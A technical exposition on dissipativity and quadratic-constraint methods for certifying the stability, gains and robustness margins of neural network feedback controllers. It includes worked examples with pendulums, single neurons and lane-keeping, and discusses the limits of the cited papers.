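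The condition V ≥ 0 alone is too weak for this. Take

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+d,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2,\qquad e=x_1 .$$

The function V = x₁² certifies a gain of one, just as it does for the first equation alone. But V is zero whenever x₁ is zero, regardless of x₂, which grows exponentially without affecting the output.

Convergence needs something more. Consider a discrete-time system with

$$x_1^{+}=\tfrac12(x_1+d),\qquad x_2^{+}=-x_2,\qquad e=x_1,$$

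where the plus sign marks the next step. Here V = 2x₁² + x₂² is positive definite and certifies a gain of one, yet x₂ flips between two values forever. The system lacks zero-state detectability, which requires the state to tend to zero whenever the input is zero and the output stays at zero.

Khong, Chen and Lanzon (2022), in *Feedback Stability Analysis via Dissipativity with Dynamic Supply Rates*, prove convergence for detectable systems in continuous time. They assume a differentiable, positive definite V and a supply rate that is negative whenever the input is zero and the output is not. With zero input, V then keeps falling until the output decays to zero, and detectability ensures that the rest of the state converges too. Koelewijn and Tóth (2021), in *Incremental Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems using the LPV Framework*, state a discrete-time version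 that doesn't assume detectability, but the flipping x₂ is a counterexample to it.

The gain supply rate is negative when d = 0 and the output e is nonzero, as the condition on the supply requires. So is the supply rate for output strict passivity, because of its −ε‖e‖² term. Passivity alone does not meet the condition, because its supply rate dᵀe is zero at d = 0 for every output. The mass on a spring with friction is detectable from its velocity, because it can stay at rest only at q = 0.

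How far from the equilibrium does this reach? Replace the spring with one whose pull fades at long range, leave out the friction, and let the mass be one, so that

$$V=\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12\,\frac{q^2}{1+q^2}.$$

This energy is positive definite, but the spring can hold at most half a unit. A mass that leaves q = 0 at speed 2 has two units of energy, so its speed stays above √3 and it never returns. The sublevel sets V ≤ c are bounded only for c < ½. If V instead grows without limit as the state moves away from the origin in any direction, every sublevel set is bounded, and Khong and colleagues' result covers every starting state.

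### Disturbances that last

An integrator, dx/dt = u with output y = x, is passive, since V = ½x² changes at the rate uy. If it starts from rest with the constant input u = 1, then x = t and V = t²/2, which both go to infinity. The dissipation inequality still holds because the supply rate uy = t grows too. The supply rate depends on the system's own output, so a bounded input can deliver unlimited supply.

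The gain supply rate is at most γ²‖d‖², whatever the output. A disturbance of finite total energy can therefore raise V by only a finite amount. A disturbance with ‖d_k‖ = D at every step gives

$$V(x_K)\;\le\;V(x_0)+\gamma^2KD^2,$$

and this limit grows with the number of steps K.

The state really can run away with it. Let a single neuron control an integrator, and take the size of the neuron's output as the quantity of interest:

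$$\dot x=-\tanh x+d,\qquad e=\tanh x,\qquad V=2\ln\cosh x .$$

The supply for gain one exceeds dV/dt by (d − e)², so the gain from d to e is at most one. V is positive definite and grows without limit as |x| does, the system is detectable, and every undisturbed trajectory converges to zero. But the neuron's force is at most one in magnitude, so under a constant disturbance d = 2, x grows without limit at a rate of at least one. The gain inequality still holds because e stays below one, so the certificate bounds the control effort but not the state.

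### A storage function that leaks

The repair is to make V lose a fixed fraction of itself at every step:

$$V(x_{k+1})\;\le\;(1-a)\,V(x_k)+b\,\|d_k\|^2,\qquad 0<a\le1 .$$

If ‖d_k‖ ≤ D throughout, applying this k times gives a geometric series,

$$V(x_k)\;\le\;(1-a)^kV(x_0)+\frac{bD^2}{a}\bigl(1-(1-a)^k\bigr).$$

With a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and D = 0.2, the disturbance can add at most 0.02 to V per step, and V loses a tenth of its value per step. The two balance at V = bD²/a = 0.2. From V(x₀) = 1, the bound on V falls to 0.48 after 10 steps and 0.204 after 50, approaching 0.2. Without this loss, the bound would grow to 2 after 50 steps and 21 after 1,000.

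To get back to the state, suppose c₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖² for positive constants c₁ and c₂. Then

$$\|x_k\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c_2}{c_1}}\,(1-a)^{k/2}\,\|x_0\|+\sqrt{\frac{b}{a\,c_1}}\;D .$$

The influence of the starting state dies away, and the bound on the state then depends only on the size of the disturbance. Eduardo Sontag introduced this property in 1989 as input-to-state stability, with general increasing functions in place of the constants. In the example with V = ‖x‖², the state ends up within √0.2 ≈ 0.45 of the equilibrium. The one-neuron loop converges without disturbances, but it is not input-to-state stable.

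In continuous time, the corresponding condition is dV/dt ≤ −λV + s, which Khong and colleagues call exponential dissipativity. With s = b‖d‖², it gives the limit bD²/λ.

A gain certificate sometimes implies the leaking inequality. If ‖e‖² ≥ aV(x) at every state, the term −‖e‖² in the supply rate is at most −aV(x), so the inequality holds with b = γ². A quadratic V satisfies this condition if the output includes every state variable. The condition usually fails when the controller has memory, because the output includes the rod's angle and speed but not the controller's internal state.

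### Why a local certificate needs an invariant set

The condition with the leak also yields forward-invariant sets. If V(x_k) ≤ c and c ≥ bD²/a, then

$$V(x_{k+1})\;\le\;(1-a)c+bD^2\;\le\;c,$$

so a trajectory that starts in the sublevel set V ≤ c never leaves it.

This matters most when someone has proved the inequality only on a region R, as for the pendulum. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes that dissipativity of nonlinear systems often holds only near an equilibrium. A proof that the state stays in R cannot assume the inequality at later times, because that would assume the state is still in R. A sublevel set inside R avoids this circularity. If the state starts in the set, the inequality holds at the first step, so the next state is also in the set, and the same argument applies at every later step.

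Let m be the smallest value of V outside R, and suppose m = 0.5 in the numerical example. Any c from 0.2 up to just under 0.5 then gives an invariant set on which the certificate is valid. Such a set exists as long as the disturbance bound D is below about 0.316, the value at which bD²/a reaches 0.5.

In continuous time, checking V on the boundary of R is enough, because a trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave. A discrete-time trajectory can jump over it. If V is a neural network, it may be small far from R, and a single step could land there without violating V ≤ c. The check must therefore cover the whole sublevel set, or show separately that no step leaves R.

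For the neuron and the integrator, the interval |x| ≤ 2 is invariant if |d| ≤ tanh 2 ≈ 0.96, because the neuron can then cancel the disturbance at both ends of the interval. No bounded set is invariant for all disturbances with |d| ≤ 2.

In *Local Dissipativity Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, Strong and Bridgeman (2025) build invariance into the definition of local dissipativity. A system is locally dissipative on a set Ω if the dissipation inequality holds for the inputs that keep the state in Ω forever, and these inputs must include a neighbourhood of zero. They then divide Ω into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and search for a storage function that is affine on each. A matrix inequality checked at the corners of a simplex, with an allowance for curvature between them, ensures that the dissipation inequality holds at every point inside. A user must still show that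 the disturbances the system meets in operation are among the inputs the definition admits. Junnarkar and colleagues show this for their pendulum with a separate invariance condition.

### Two systems in a loop

So far V has belonged to one system with one input. The theory was also meant for systems that drive each other. Let system 1 be the plant and system 2 the controller, with storage functions V₁ and V₂, and connect them in negative feedback:

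$$u_1=r_1-y_2,\qquad u_2=r_2+y_1 .$$

Here r₁ is a disturbance on the plant's input and r₂ an error in the measurement.

Suppose both systems are passive. Adding their dissipation inequalities gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(V_1+V_2)\;\le\;y_1^\top(r_1-y_2)+y_2^\top(r_2+y_1)=y_1^\top r_1+y_2^\top r_2 .$$

The internal terms cancel because each system receives the energy the other delivers. This gives the passivity theorem: the loop is passive, and without r₁ and r₂ the sum V₁ + V₂ never rises, so the equilibrium is stable if the sum is positive definite.

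A finite gain requires more than passivity of both systems, although *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Robust Dynamic Output Feedback* (2022) summarises the theorem as input-output stability for any two passive systems. For example, an integrator and a controller whose output is always zero are both passive, but when they are connected in a loop, a constant nonzero r₁ drives the integrator's output to infinity. If both systems are output strictly passive, with constants ε₁ and ε₂, the right-hand side also includes the terms −ε₁‖y₁‖² − ε₂‖y₂‖², and the loop has a gain of at most 1/min(ε₁, ε₂).

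A surplus in one system can make up for a shortage in the other. Write the supply rates as

$$s_i=y_i^\top u_i-\delta_i\|u_i\|^2-\varepsilon_i\|y_i\|^2,$$

and allow δᵢ and εᵢ, known as passivity indices, to be negative. With r₁ = r₂ = 0 the supplies add up to

$$-(\delta_2+\varepsilon_1)\|y_1\|^2-(\delta_1+\varepsilon_2)\|y_2\|^2 ,$$

so Khong and colleagues require both sums of indices to be positive. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) uses negative indices to measure how far a device may depart from passivity before it endangers the grid.

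The indices also show why the one-neuron loop fails. The integrator has δ₁ = ε₁ = 0. For the neuron, u·tanh u ≥ tanh²u, so ε₂ = 1 is allowed, but tanh levels off, so no positive δ₂ works for all u. The sum δ₂ + ε₁ is therefore zero, and nothing damps the integrator's state when it is large. On |x| ≤ 2 the neuron does have a surplus, for example with δ₂ = 0.24 and ε₂ = 0.5.

The passivity theorem can also rescue the pendulum's mechanical energy, which is largest at the upright position. Ignore the torque limit and let the controller act like a spring and a damper, with torque −kθ − cω. From its input ω to its output kθ + cω this controller is passive, with storage ½kθ². The sum of the two storage functions is

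$$W=\tfrac12m\ell^2\omega^2+mg\ell(1+\cos\theta)+\tfrac12k\theta^2,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=-(\mu+c)\,\omega^2+\omega d .$$

At θ = 0, the gravity term in W has curvature −mgℓ ≈ −0.736 Nm, and the controller term has curvature k. For k = 1 Nm/rad, W has its only minimum where the rod is upright and at rest, and W minus its minimum value is a storage function for the loop. Without a disturbance, the rod converges to this state because it can stay still only where kθ = mgℓ sin θ, which for this k holds only at θ = 0. A steady disturbance of 0.075 Nm shifts the resting angle to about 16 degrees.

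If the systems have finite gains γ₁ and γ₂ instead, the signs in the loop do not matter. Weight the second storage function by a number τ > 0. With r₁ = r₂ = 0,

$$\frac{d}{dt}(V_1+\tau V_2)\;\le\;-(1-\tau\gamma_2^2)\|y_1\|^2-(\tau-\gamma_1^2)\|y_2\|^2 .$$

Both brackets are positive if γ₁² < τ < 1/γ₂², and such a τ exists exactly when γ₁γ₂ < 1, which is the condition in the small-gain theorem. For γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 0.4, any τ between 4 and 6.25 works. With the disturbance r₁ present, each pass around the loop multiplies the size of the signal by at most γ₁γ₂ = 0.8, so the gain from r₁ to y₁ is at most γ₁/(1 − γ₁γ₂) = 10.

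Without control, an upright pendulum has no finite gain, because a brief push makes it fall and it does not return upright. The small-gain theorem is useful only when a simpler controller already holds the rod up and the neural network adds a correction to that controller's output.

### Networks of dissipative parts

The same addition works for any number of parts. Let part i have storage function Vᵢ and a quadratic supply rate with matrices Qᵢ, Sᵢ and Rᵢ. Stack the inputs into u and the outputs into y, and let a matrix H describe the wiring, u = Hy + r. Choose positive weights αᵢ and put the blocks αᵢQᵢ, αᵢSᵢ and αᵢRᵢ on the diagonals of matrices Q̂, Ŝ and R̂. For r = 0,

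$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i\alpha_iV_i\;\le\;y^\top\hat Qy+2y^\top\hat SHy+y^\top H^\top\hat RHy .$$

The weighted sum therefore never rises if

$$\hat Q+\hat SH+H^\top\hat S^\top+H^\top\hat RH\;\preceq\;0 .$$

If the matrix is negative definite, say at most −μI, the network also has a finite gain from r to y. With M = Ŝ + HᵀR̂, the terms that contain r are 2yᵀMr + rᵀR̂r, and half of the −μ‖y‖² is enough to absorb the mixed one:

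$$2y^\top Mr\;\le\;\frac{\mu}{2}\|y\|^2+\frac{2}{\mu}\|Mr\|^2 .$$

The remaining terms, −½μ‖y‖² plus a multiple of ‖r‖², form a gain supply rate up to scaling. This is an instance of a general result, quoted in *Communication-Aware Dissipative Output Feedback Control* (2026), that a system has a finite L2 gain exactly when it is dissipative for some quadratic supply rate with a negative definite Q.

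The matrix test includes the passivity and small-gain theorems as special cases. The matrix is zero for two passive parts in negative feedback, and diagonal with entries τγ₂² − 1 and γ₁² − τ for two parts with finite gains γ₁ and γ₂.

Three parts in a ring show what the extra generality buys. Let each part obey dx/dt = −x + gu with output x, and let each drive the next, with one change of sign on the way round. The gain of each part is g, so a small-gain argument needs g < 1. But each part is also output strictly passive, since V = x²/(2g) rises at the rate xu − x²/g. With these supply rates and equal weights, the test matrix is

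$$\begin{bmatrix}-1/g&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&-1/g&\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&\tfrac12&-1/g\end{bmatrix},$$

whose largest eigenvalue is ½ − 1/g. The test therefore succeeds for every g < 2. The ring's own dynamics have eigenvalues with real part −1 + g/2, so it does become unstable beyond g = 2, and the test loses nothing here.

Arcak, Meissen and Packard (2016) wrote the standard book on the subject, *Networks of Dissipative Systems*, with case studies on biological networks, vehicle fleets and Internet congestion control. They aim to certify systems that are too large to analyse as a whole. Each part needs only its own small search for a storage function, and only the supply rates enter the network test. A part usually has many valid supply rates, so the difficulty is finding a combination that passes this test. The test is a matrix condition that is linear in the weighted supply matrices,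 so one solver can search for these matrices and for quadratic storage functions of linear parts at the same time.

There are stable loops that no sum of storage functions certifies for the given supply rates. Repášová and van Waarde (2026), in *A Generalized Stability Theorem for Interconnections of Dissipative Behaviors*, give an example with two linear systems whose supply rate is the input times the derivative of the output. In positive feedback, u₁ = y₂ and u₂ = y₁, the supplies add up to

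$$\dot y_1^\top y_2+\dot y_2^\top y_1=\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(y_1^\top y_2\bigr),$$

which can have either sign. V₁ + V₂ may therefore rise, but V₁ + V₂ − y₁ᵀy₂ cannot. For their two systems a solver found storage functions that make this difference positive, which proves stability. The correction term depends on both systems at once, so some of the independence between the parts is gone.

*On Structured Lyapunov Functions and Dissipativity in Interconnected LTI Systems* (2019) proves that if a linear network whose graph has no cycles has a Lyapunov function that is a sum of quadratics, one for each part, then the parts are dissipative for supply rates that cancel along each link. In these networks, checking dissipativity part by part therefore misses only systems that have no such Lyapunov function.

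### Certifying plant and controller separately

These theorems suggest analysing the plant and the neural controller separately. The designer first finds a supply rate for the plant, from physics or a matrix inequality, then uses the matrix test to determine which supply rates are acceptable for the controller. Training must produce a network that is dissipative for one of them. This step does not require the plant's equations, and the controller can be retrained or replaced without a new proof for the plant. The same controller is also safe with any other plant that is dissipative for the same supply rate.

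In the pendulum example, a network could set the damping coefficient c from the current angle and speed. If its last layer can output only non-negative numbers, then dW/dt ≤ −μω² + ωd for any weights, so training cannot break the guarantee. However, this restricts the network to removing energy. The certificate doesn't cover a policy that briefly adds energy to recover faster, even if it works well.

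The feedback connection must meet two conditions that the properties of its parts do not guarantee. First, the loop equations must have a solution, and they may not if both outputs respond to their inputs without delay. For instance, if y₁ = u₁ and y₂ = −u₂, negative feedback gives u₁ = r₁ + r₂ + u₁, which is impossible unless r₁ + r₂ = 0. Second, if the plant's certificate is local, the sublevel set of V₁ + τV₂ must fit inside the region where both certificates hold.

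### Comparing two trajectories

All these bounds measure the distance from one equilibrium. A controller that follows a moving reference or leans into a steady wind operates somewhere else. Consider

$$\dot x=-x-2\sin x+d,\qquad e=x .$$

The restoring term x + 2 sin x always has the same sign as x and is at least 0.56|x| in size, so the system converges to zero when undisturbed, is input-to-state stable, and has a gain below 1.8. If the input d is held constant at π, the state can settle at either 1.25 or 5.04, depending on where it starts. Two trajectories that start at 3.1 and 3.2 under this same input end up almost 3.8 apart.

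For this kind of reason, *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (2019) argues that an ordinary L2 gain cannot guarantee tracking or the rejection of disturbances in a nonlinear system. Incremental dissipativity can. Its storage function has two arguments, with V(x, x) = 0, and for any two trajectories

$$V(x_{k+1},x'_{k+1})-V(x_k,x'_k)\;\le\;s(d_k-d'_k,\;e_k-e'_k).$$

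Ordinary dissipativity is the special case of incremental dissipativity in which the second trajectory stays at the equilibrium. In a linear system, the difference between two trajectories is itself a trajectory, so the two notions coincide.

Koelewijn and Tóth reduce the condition to matrix inequalities. They take V = (x − x′)ᵀP(x − x′) with P positive definite. For the gain supply rate and an output e = H(x), they require

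$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top PA-P+C^\top C&A^\top PB\\ B^\top PA&B^\top PB-\gamma^2I\end{bmatrix}\preceq0,\qquad A=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x},\ \ B=\frac{\partial F}{\partial d},\ \ C=\frac{\partial H}{\partial x},$$

at every x and d in a convex region that contains the trajectories. The proof joins the two starting states by a straight line and does the same with the two inputs. This gives a continuous family of trajectories between the original two. Each differs infinitesimally from its neighbour, and that difference obeys the linearised equations, so the matrix inequality applies to it. Adding up along the family gives the result for the two ends.

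The condition is hard to satisfy when a single matrix P must work for the whole region. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) relaxes it by letting the matrix depend on the state, and shows that the relaxed condition still implies incremental dissipativity.

Incremental bounds tend to be numerically weaker than ordinary ones. In the one-neuron loop on |x| ≤ 2, the ordinary gain from d to x depends on the ratio tanh(x)/x, which is at least 0.48, so the gain is at most 2.1. The incremental gain depends on the slope of tanh, which falls to 0.07 at the ends of the interval, so its bound is 14.

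Unlike the ordinary bound, the incremental bound limits how far the response to an input that never occurred in training can differ from a recorded response. Suppose the incremental gain is at most 3, and a new wind differs by 0.1, as a root sum of squares, from one recorded in simulation. From the same starting state, the two responses then differ by at most 0.3 in the same measure. One test run thus covers all nearby inputs, though the bound becomes useless for very different winds. If V(x, x′) also loses a fixed fraction of its value per step and lies between two multiples of ‖x − x′‖², the loop is incrementally stable, as Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantee for imitation learning requires.

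Some ordinary systems are not incrementally passive, however, and Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni (2022), in *On the incremental form of dissipativity*, give the example of an integrator followed by a saturating function. Take dx/dt = u and y = tanh x. If we start two copies at x = 3 and move one to 4, this takes less than 0.005 of supply, because tanh is almost flat there. Applying the same input to both until they are at 0 and 1 requires no supply. Moving the second copy back to 0, where tanh is steep, returns 0.43. We can then move both to 3 with equal inputs and repeat the cycle indefinitely. The available storage is therefore infinite, so no incremental storage function exists, although ln cosh x proves ordinary passivity. Sepulchre and colleagues suspect that the definition admits too many input signals, and suggest restricting it, for example to signals of limited bandwidth. Until someone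 works out such a restriction, a modular proof based on incremental passivity cannot include these systems.

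## Certifying a given controller with quadratic constraints on its activations

Ordinary training neither makes a controller passive nor limits its gain, so theorems that treat plant and controller separately seldom apply to an already trained network. An analysis can instead separate the activations from the rest of the loop. The activations are the only nonlinear part of the network, and each is a simple, known function of one number. The plant and all the weights together form a single linear system.

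### Pulling the activations out

Take a linear plant x_{k+1} = A x_k + B_G u_k + E d_k and a network with two hidden layers and no biases. Call the inputs of the activations v and their outputs w. Then v¹ = W¹x, v² = W²w¹ and u = W³w², or, stacked,

$$\begin{bmatrix}v^1\\v^2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}W^1\\0\end{bmatrix}x+\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\W^2&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}w^1\\w^2\end{bmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{bmatrix}0&W^3\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}w^1\\w^2\end{bmatrix}.$$

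Any number of layers fits the same pattern, so the closed loop has the form

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bw_k+Ed_k,\qquad v_k=Cx_k+Dw_k,\qquad e_k=Hx_k,\qquad w_k=\phi(v_k).$$

Only the last equation is nonlinear. B, C and D contain the trained weights, which are known numbers. If the network has biases, the activations may be nonzero at equilibrium, and Yin and colleagues then measure v and w relative to their equilibrium values.

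If a controller has memory, x also includes its internal state. If D can also be a full matrix, the activations w have to be found by solving w = φ(Cx + Dw). Such a controller is called a recurrent implicit neural network (RINN), and one must check that this equation has exactly one solution.

### Sectors and slopes

The curve of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = v. We can write this as a quadratic constraint, an inequality that every input-output pair of the activation satisfies:

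$$(w-\alpha v)(\beta v-w)\ge0,\qquad \alpha=0,\ \beta=1.$$

The curve then lies in the sector [α, β], the double wedge between the lines of slope α and β. The function max(0, v) lies in the same sector [0, 1].

If v stays between −v̄ and v̄, tanh satisfies a tighter local sector constraint, [α, 1], where α = tanh(v̄)/v̄. For v̄ = 1, the sector is [0.76, 1].

A sector compares the curve only with the origin. A slope constraint compares any two points on it. Since tanh never falls and never rises faster than its input,

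$$(w-w')\bigl((v-v')-(w-w')\bigr)\ge0\qquad\text{for }w=\tanh v,\ w'=\tanh v'.$$

### The multiplier argument

For V = xᵀPx, the dissipation inequality must hold for all x and d when w comes from the activations. Demanding it for every conceivable w would be hopeless, because w would then act as a second disturbance that supplies nothing and may be as large as it likes. The way out is to demand, for all x, w and d,

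$$V(x)-V(Ax+Bw+Ed)+s(d,Hx)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i-w_i),\qquad\lambda_i\ge0 .$$

When w = φ(v), every term on the right is non-negative, so the left side is too, which is the dissipation inequality. The right side can be negative if w lies outside the sectors, and the condition then allows the left side to be negative too. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure and the numbers λᵢ multipliers.

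Both sides are quadratic in (x, w, d). Put the multipliers on the diagonal of Λ, and the sector bounds on the diagonals of α and β. For the gain supply rate, the condition says that

$$\begin{bmatrix}P-H^\top H&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&\gamma^2I\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}A^\top\\B^\top\\E^\top\end{bmatrix}P\begin{bmatrix}A&B&E\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}C&D&0\\0&I&0\end{bmatrix}^\top\begin{bmatrix}-\alpha\beta\Lambda&\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)\Lambda\\\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)\Lambda&-\Lambda\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}C&D&0\\0&I&0\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

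As for a linear system, this is an LMI, now in P, Λ and γ².

A solution proves the gain bound, but a loop may meet the bound even when no solution exists. This can happen because the sectors admit functions other than the actual activations, including ones that change from step to step, or because the proof needs a non-quadratic storage function. With several constraints, there may also be a suitable P but no multipliers to go with it, though this problem does not arise with a single neuron.

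### One neuron, worked through

Consider

$$x_{k+1}=1.2\,x_k-0.8\tanh(x_k)+d_k,\qquad e_k=x_k .$$

The global sector [0, 1] contains the function w = 0, so a certificate based on it would also have to cover the loop without the neuron, x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k, whose state grows by a fifth at every step. The LMI therefore has no solution. No global certificate can exist, because the real loop also diverges if it starts beyond |x| ≈ 4.0, where the neuron's correction of at most 0.8 no longer outweighs the growth of 0.2|x|.

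Now restrict x to |x| ≤ 1.9. There tanh lies in the sector [0.5, 1], so one undisturbed step multiplies x by a factor between 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. With P = 5, γ² = 25 and λ = 16, the matrix in the LMI is

$$\begin{bmatrix}4.8&-7.2&-6\\-7.2&12.8&4\\-6&4&20\end{bmatrix},$$

and the quadratic expression that belongs to it is a sum of squares,

$$20\,(d-0.3x+0.2w)^2+3\,(x-2w)^2\ge0 .$$

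So V = 5x² proves a gain of 5. Both squares vanish when w = x/2 and d = 0.2x. The neuron is then on the lower edge of its sector, and a constant d holds the state at x = 5d, so no smaller gain is possible for the whole sector.

The proof is valid only while |x| ≤ 1.9. Since the output is the whole state, ‖e‖² = V/5, and the inequality can be written as V(x_{k+1}) ≤ 0.8V(x_k) + 25d_k². Without disturbance, the storage function V therefore shrinks by at least 20% at each step. The set V ≤ 5 · 1.9² = 18.05 is forward-invariant as long as 25d² ≤ 0.2 · 18.05, which means |d| ≤ 0.38.

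The choice of 1.9 was arbitrary. Other intervals give other certificates, here with the exact sector for each:

| Interval | Sector | Largest factor | Certified gain | Allowed disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 1.0 | [0.76, 1] | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.32 | [0.66, 1] | 0.67 | 3.1 | 0.43 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1.9 | [0.50, 1] | 0.80 | 4.9 | 0.385 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3.0 | [0.33, 1] | 0.93 | 15 | 0.20 |
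| \|x\| ≤ 3.9 | [0.26, 1] | 0.995 | 200 | 0.02 |

A wide interval certifies nearly the whole region of attraction, but the certified gain is so large and the allowed disturbance so small that the certificate is of little use. The interval 1.32 allows the largest disturbance. The loop itself imposes the limit of 0.43, because a constant disturbance above it leaves no equilibrium on that side and the state grows without bound.

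In general, invariance needs a separate condition. Junnarkar and colleagues write it as a second LMI with the same P but new multipliers, and treat V(x) ≤ ρ and ‖d‖ ≤ d̄ as two more constraints. The multiplier for V(x) ≤ ρ also multiplies the unknown ρ, which makes the condition nonlinear, so they find the largest ρ by bisection.

### Regions of attraction for whole networks

The input of a neuron in the second layer depends on the outputs of the first, so its local sector is not known in advance. Yin and colleagues guess bounds |v¹ᵢ| ≤ v̄ᵢ on the inputs of the first layer and compute bounds for the later layers from them. If each output wⱼ of one layer lies within rⱼ of a centre cⱼ, then an input Σⱼyⱼwⱼ of the next layer, with weights yⱼ, lies within Σⱼ|yⱼ|rⱼ of Σⱼyⱼcⱼ. This gives an interval, and hence a sector, for every neuron.

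The guess itself needs a proof. Their region is the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 1, and the largest value of the i-th first-layer input on it is the square root of Wᵢ¹P⁻¹Wᵢ¹ᵀ, where Wᵢ¹ is the i-th row of W¹. The requirement that this be at most v̄ᵢ is again an LMI,

$$\begin{bmatrix}\bar v_i^2&W_i^1\\W_i^{1\top}&P\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The ellipse is then a forward-invariant sublevel set, so the sectors hold at every later step. Minimising the trace of P makes the ellipse large. Choosing v̄ involves the same trade-off as choosing the interval for one neuron, and the paper suggests trying a grid of values.

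A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, controls their pendulum. The pendulum's dynamics contain a nonlinear term, sin θ, which a sector constraint can handle in the same way as the activations. Replacing sin θ with θ − q leaves a linear term and a remainder q = θ − sin θ, which lies in the sector [0, 0.087] for |θ| ≤ 0.73, about 42 degrees. A local sector also describes the torque limit of 0.7 Nm. The solver then returns an ellipse of starting states from which the rod provably comes upright.

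The certified region required |v¹| ≤ 0.1. On that interval tanh lies in the sector [0.997, 1], so the proof covers only states in which the first layer is almost exactly linear.

### Constraints with memory, and uncertain plants

Nobody knows a plant exactly. Suppose the steering motor of a car adds an error q to the commanded angle p, and all we know about the error is that its gain from p is at most 0.1. It may depend on the past. Then, if the motor starts from rest,

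$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(0.01\,\|p_k\|^2-\|q_k\|^2\bigr)\ge0\qquad\text{for every }K .$$

This is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), a quadratic constraint that holds for the sum over time but not necessarily at each step. Some IQCs first pass p and q through a linear filter. The proof adds the constraint with a multiplier, as it does a sector constraint, and appends the filter's state to x. Since the constraint holds only for sums, V can rise for a while when the uncertain part returns energy it absorbed earlier. Without disturbances, V never exceeds its starting value.

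IQCs can also describe activations more sharply. The "off-by-one" constraint links a neuron's values at successive steps. For tanh it reads

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(g_k-g_{k-1}\bigr)w_k\ge0,\qquad g_k=v_k-w_k,\quad g_{-1}=0 .$$

A single term can be negative, for instance when v falls from 2 to 1, but the sum cannot be. Because w increases with g, it is the slope of a convex function J(g) with minimum J(0) = 0. Convexity gives (g_k − g_{k−1})w_k ≥ J(g_k) − J(g_{k−1}), and the right-hand sides add up to J(g_K) ≥ 0. J is therefore a storage function for the neuron. A function that jumped around inside the sector from step to step would have no such J, so the constraint rules out many functions other than the true activation that a sector constraint allows.

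Yin and colleagues test this on a car that keeps its lane at 28 m/s. The plant has four states, the controller again has 64 tanh neurons, and the steering error has a gain of at most 0.1. With |v¹| ≤ 0.6, adding the off-by-one constraint raises the determinant of the inverse of the ellipsoid's matrix from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as they state, so the region grows by a factor of about 1.9. The LMI also stays solvable for bounds on |v¹| up to 1.4, compared with 0.67 for sectors alone. At 1.4, the first layer's sector is about [0.63, 1], which extends well into its nonlinear range.

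The training runs included bends with radii as small as 200 m, which act on the car as disturbances, but the certificate assumes a straight road.

### Stability margins

Aviation regulators write robustness requirements as gain and phase margins, which say how much the strength or the timing of the control signal may change before the loop becomes unstable. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, certify a disk margin, which allows both to change at once. In its symmetric form, the plant receives the commanded signal multiplied by

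$$\frac{1+\delta/2}{1-\delta/2},\qquad|\delta|<\alpha,$$

where the complex number δ may differ from one frequency to the next. They then let δ stand for any operator with an L2 gain below α, nonlinear and time-varying ones included. This is an IQC of the same kind as the steering error, so an LMI can certify a given α, and bisection finds the largest. The stability lemma comes from an earlier paper by the same three, *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024), which uses such LMIs during training.

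Their plant is a cart that carries an upright elastic rod, and the controller is a RINN with two internal states and 16 tanh neurons. They require α = 0.353, which allows the actuator to deliver 70% to 143% of the commanded force, a margin of 3 dB, or to shift its phase by up to 20 degrees.

The certificate uses the global sector [0, 1]. As with the single neuron, this sector includes activations that always return zero, so the linear part of the controller must stabilise the plant on its own. The neurons can still improve performance. In three training runs each, the certified RINN earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with 1,500 for a linear controller with the same margin and 3,000 for networks without any margin.

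These rewards come from a simulation with a bending rod and four states, whereas the certificate covers a rigid model with two states. No calculation shows that the bending falls within the disk. The simulation also caps the force at 20 N, a limit the model leaves out. The disk covers the resulting loss of force for commands up to about 28 N, at which 70% of the commanded force is still applied.

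### Staying close to a trusted model

Stability says little about how a loop behaves on the way to its target. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, bound the distance between the neural loop and a linear reference loop that engineers already trust. Both start from the same state. Let ζ = x − x̂ be the difference between them, π the network and π\* the trusted controller. The difference between the two control signals splits into

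$$\pi(x)-\pi^*(\hat x)=\bigl[\pi(x)-\pi(\hat x)\bigr]+\bigl[\pi(\hat x)-\pi^*(\hat x)\bigr].$$

By the mean value theorem, the first bracket is the network's Jacobian at some point between x̂ and x, multiplied by ζ. The second is the training error along the reference path. They linearise it at the origin and put a quadratic constraint on the remainder. What is left is a system for ζ, driven by the reference signal r and the reference state x̂, and a matrix inequality bounds its gain:

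$$\|y-\hat y\|_2\;\le\;\gamma\sqrt{\|r\|_2^2+\|\hat x\|_2^2}.$$

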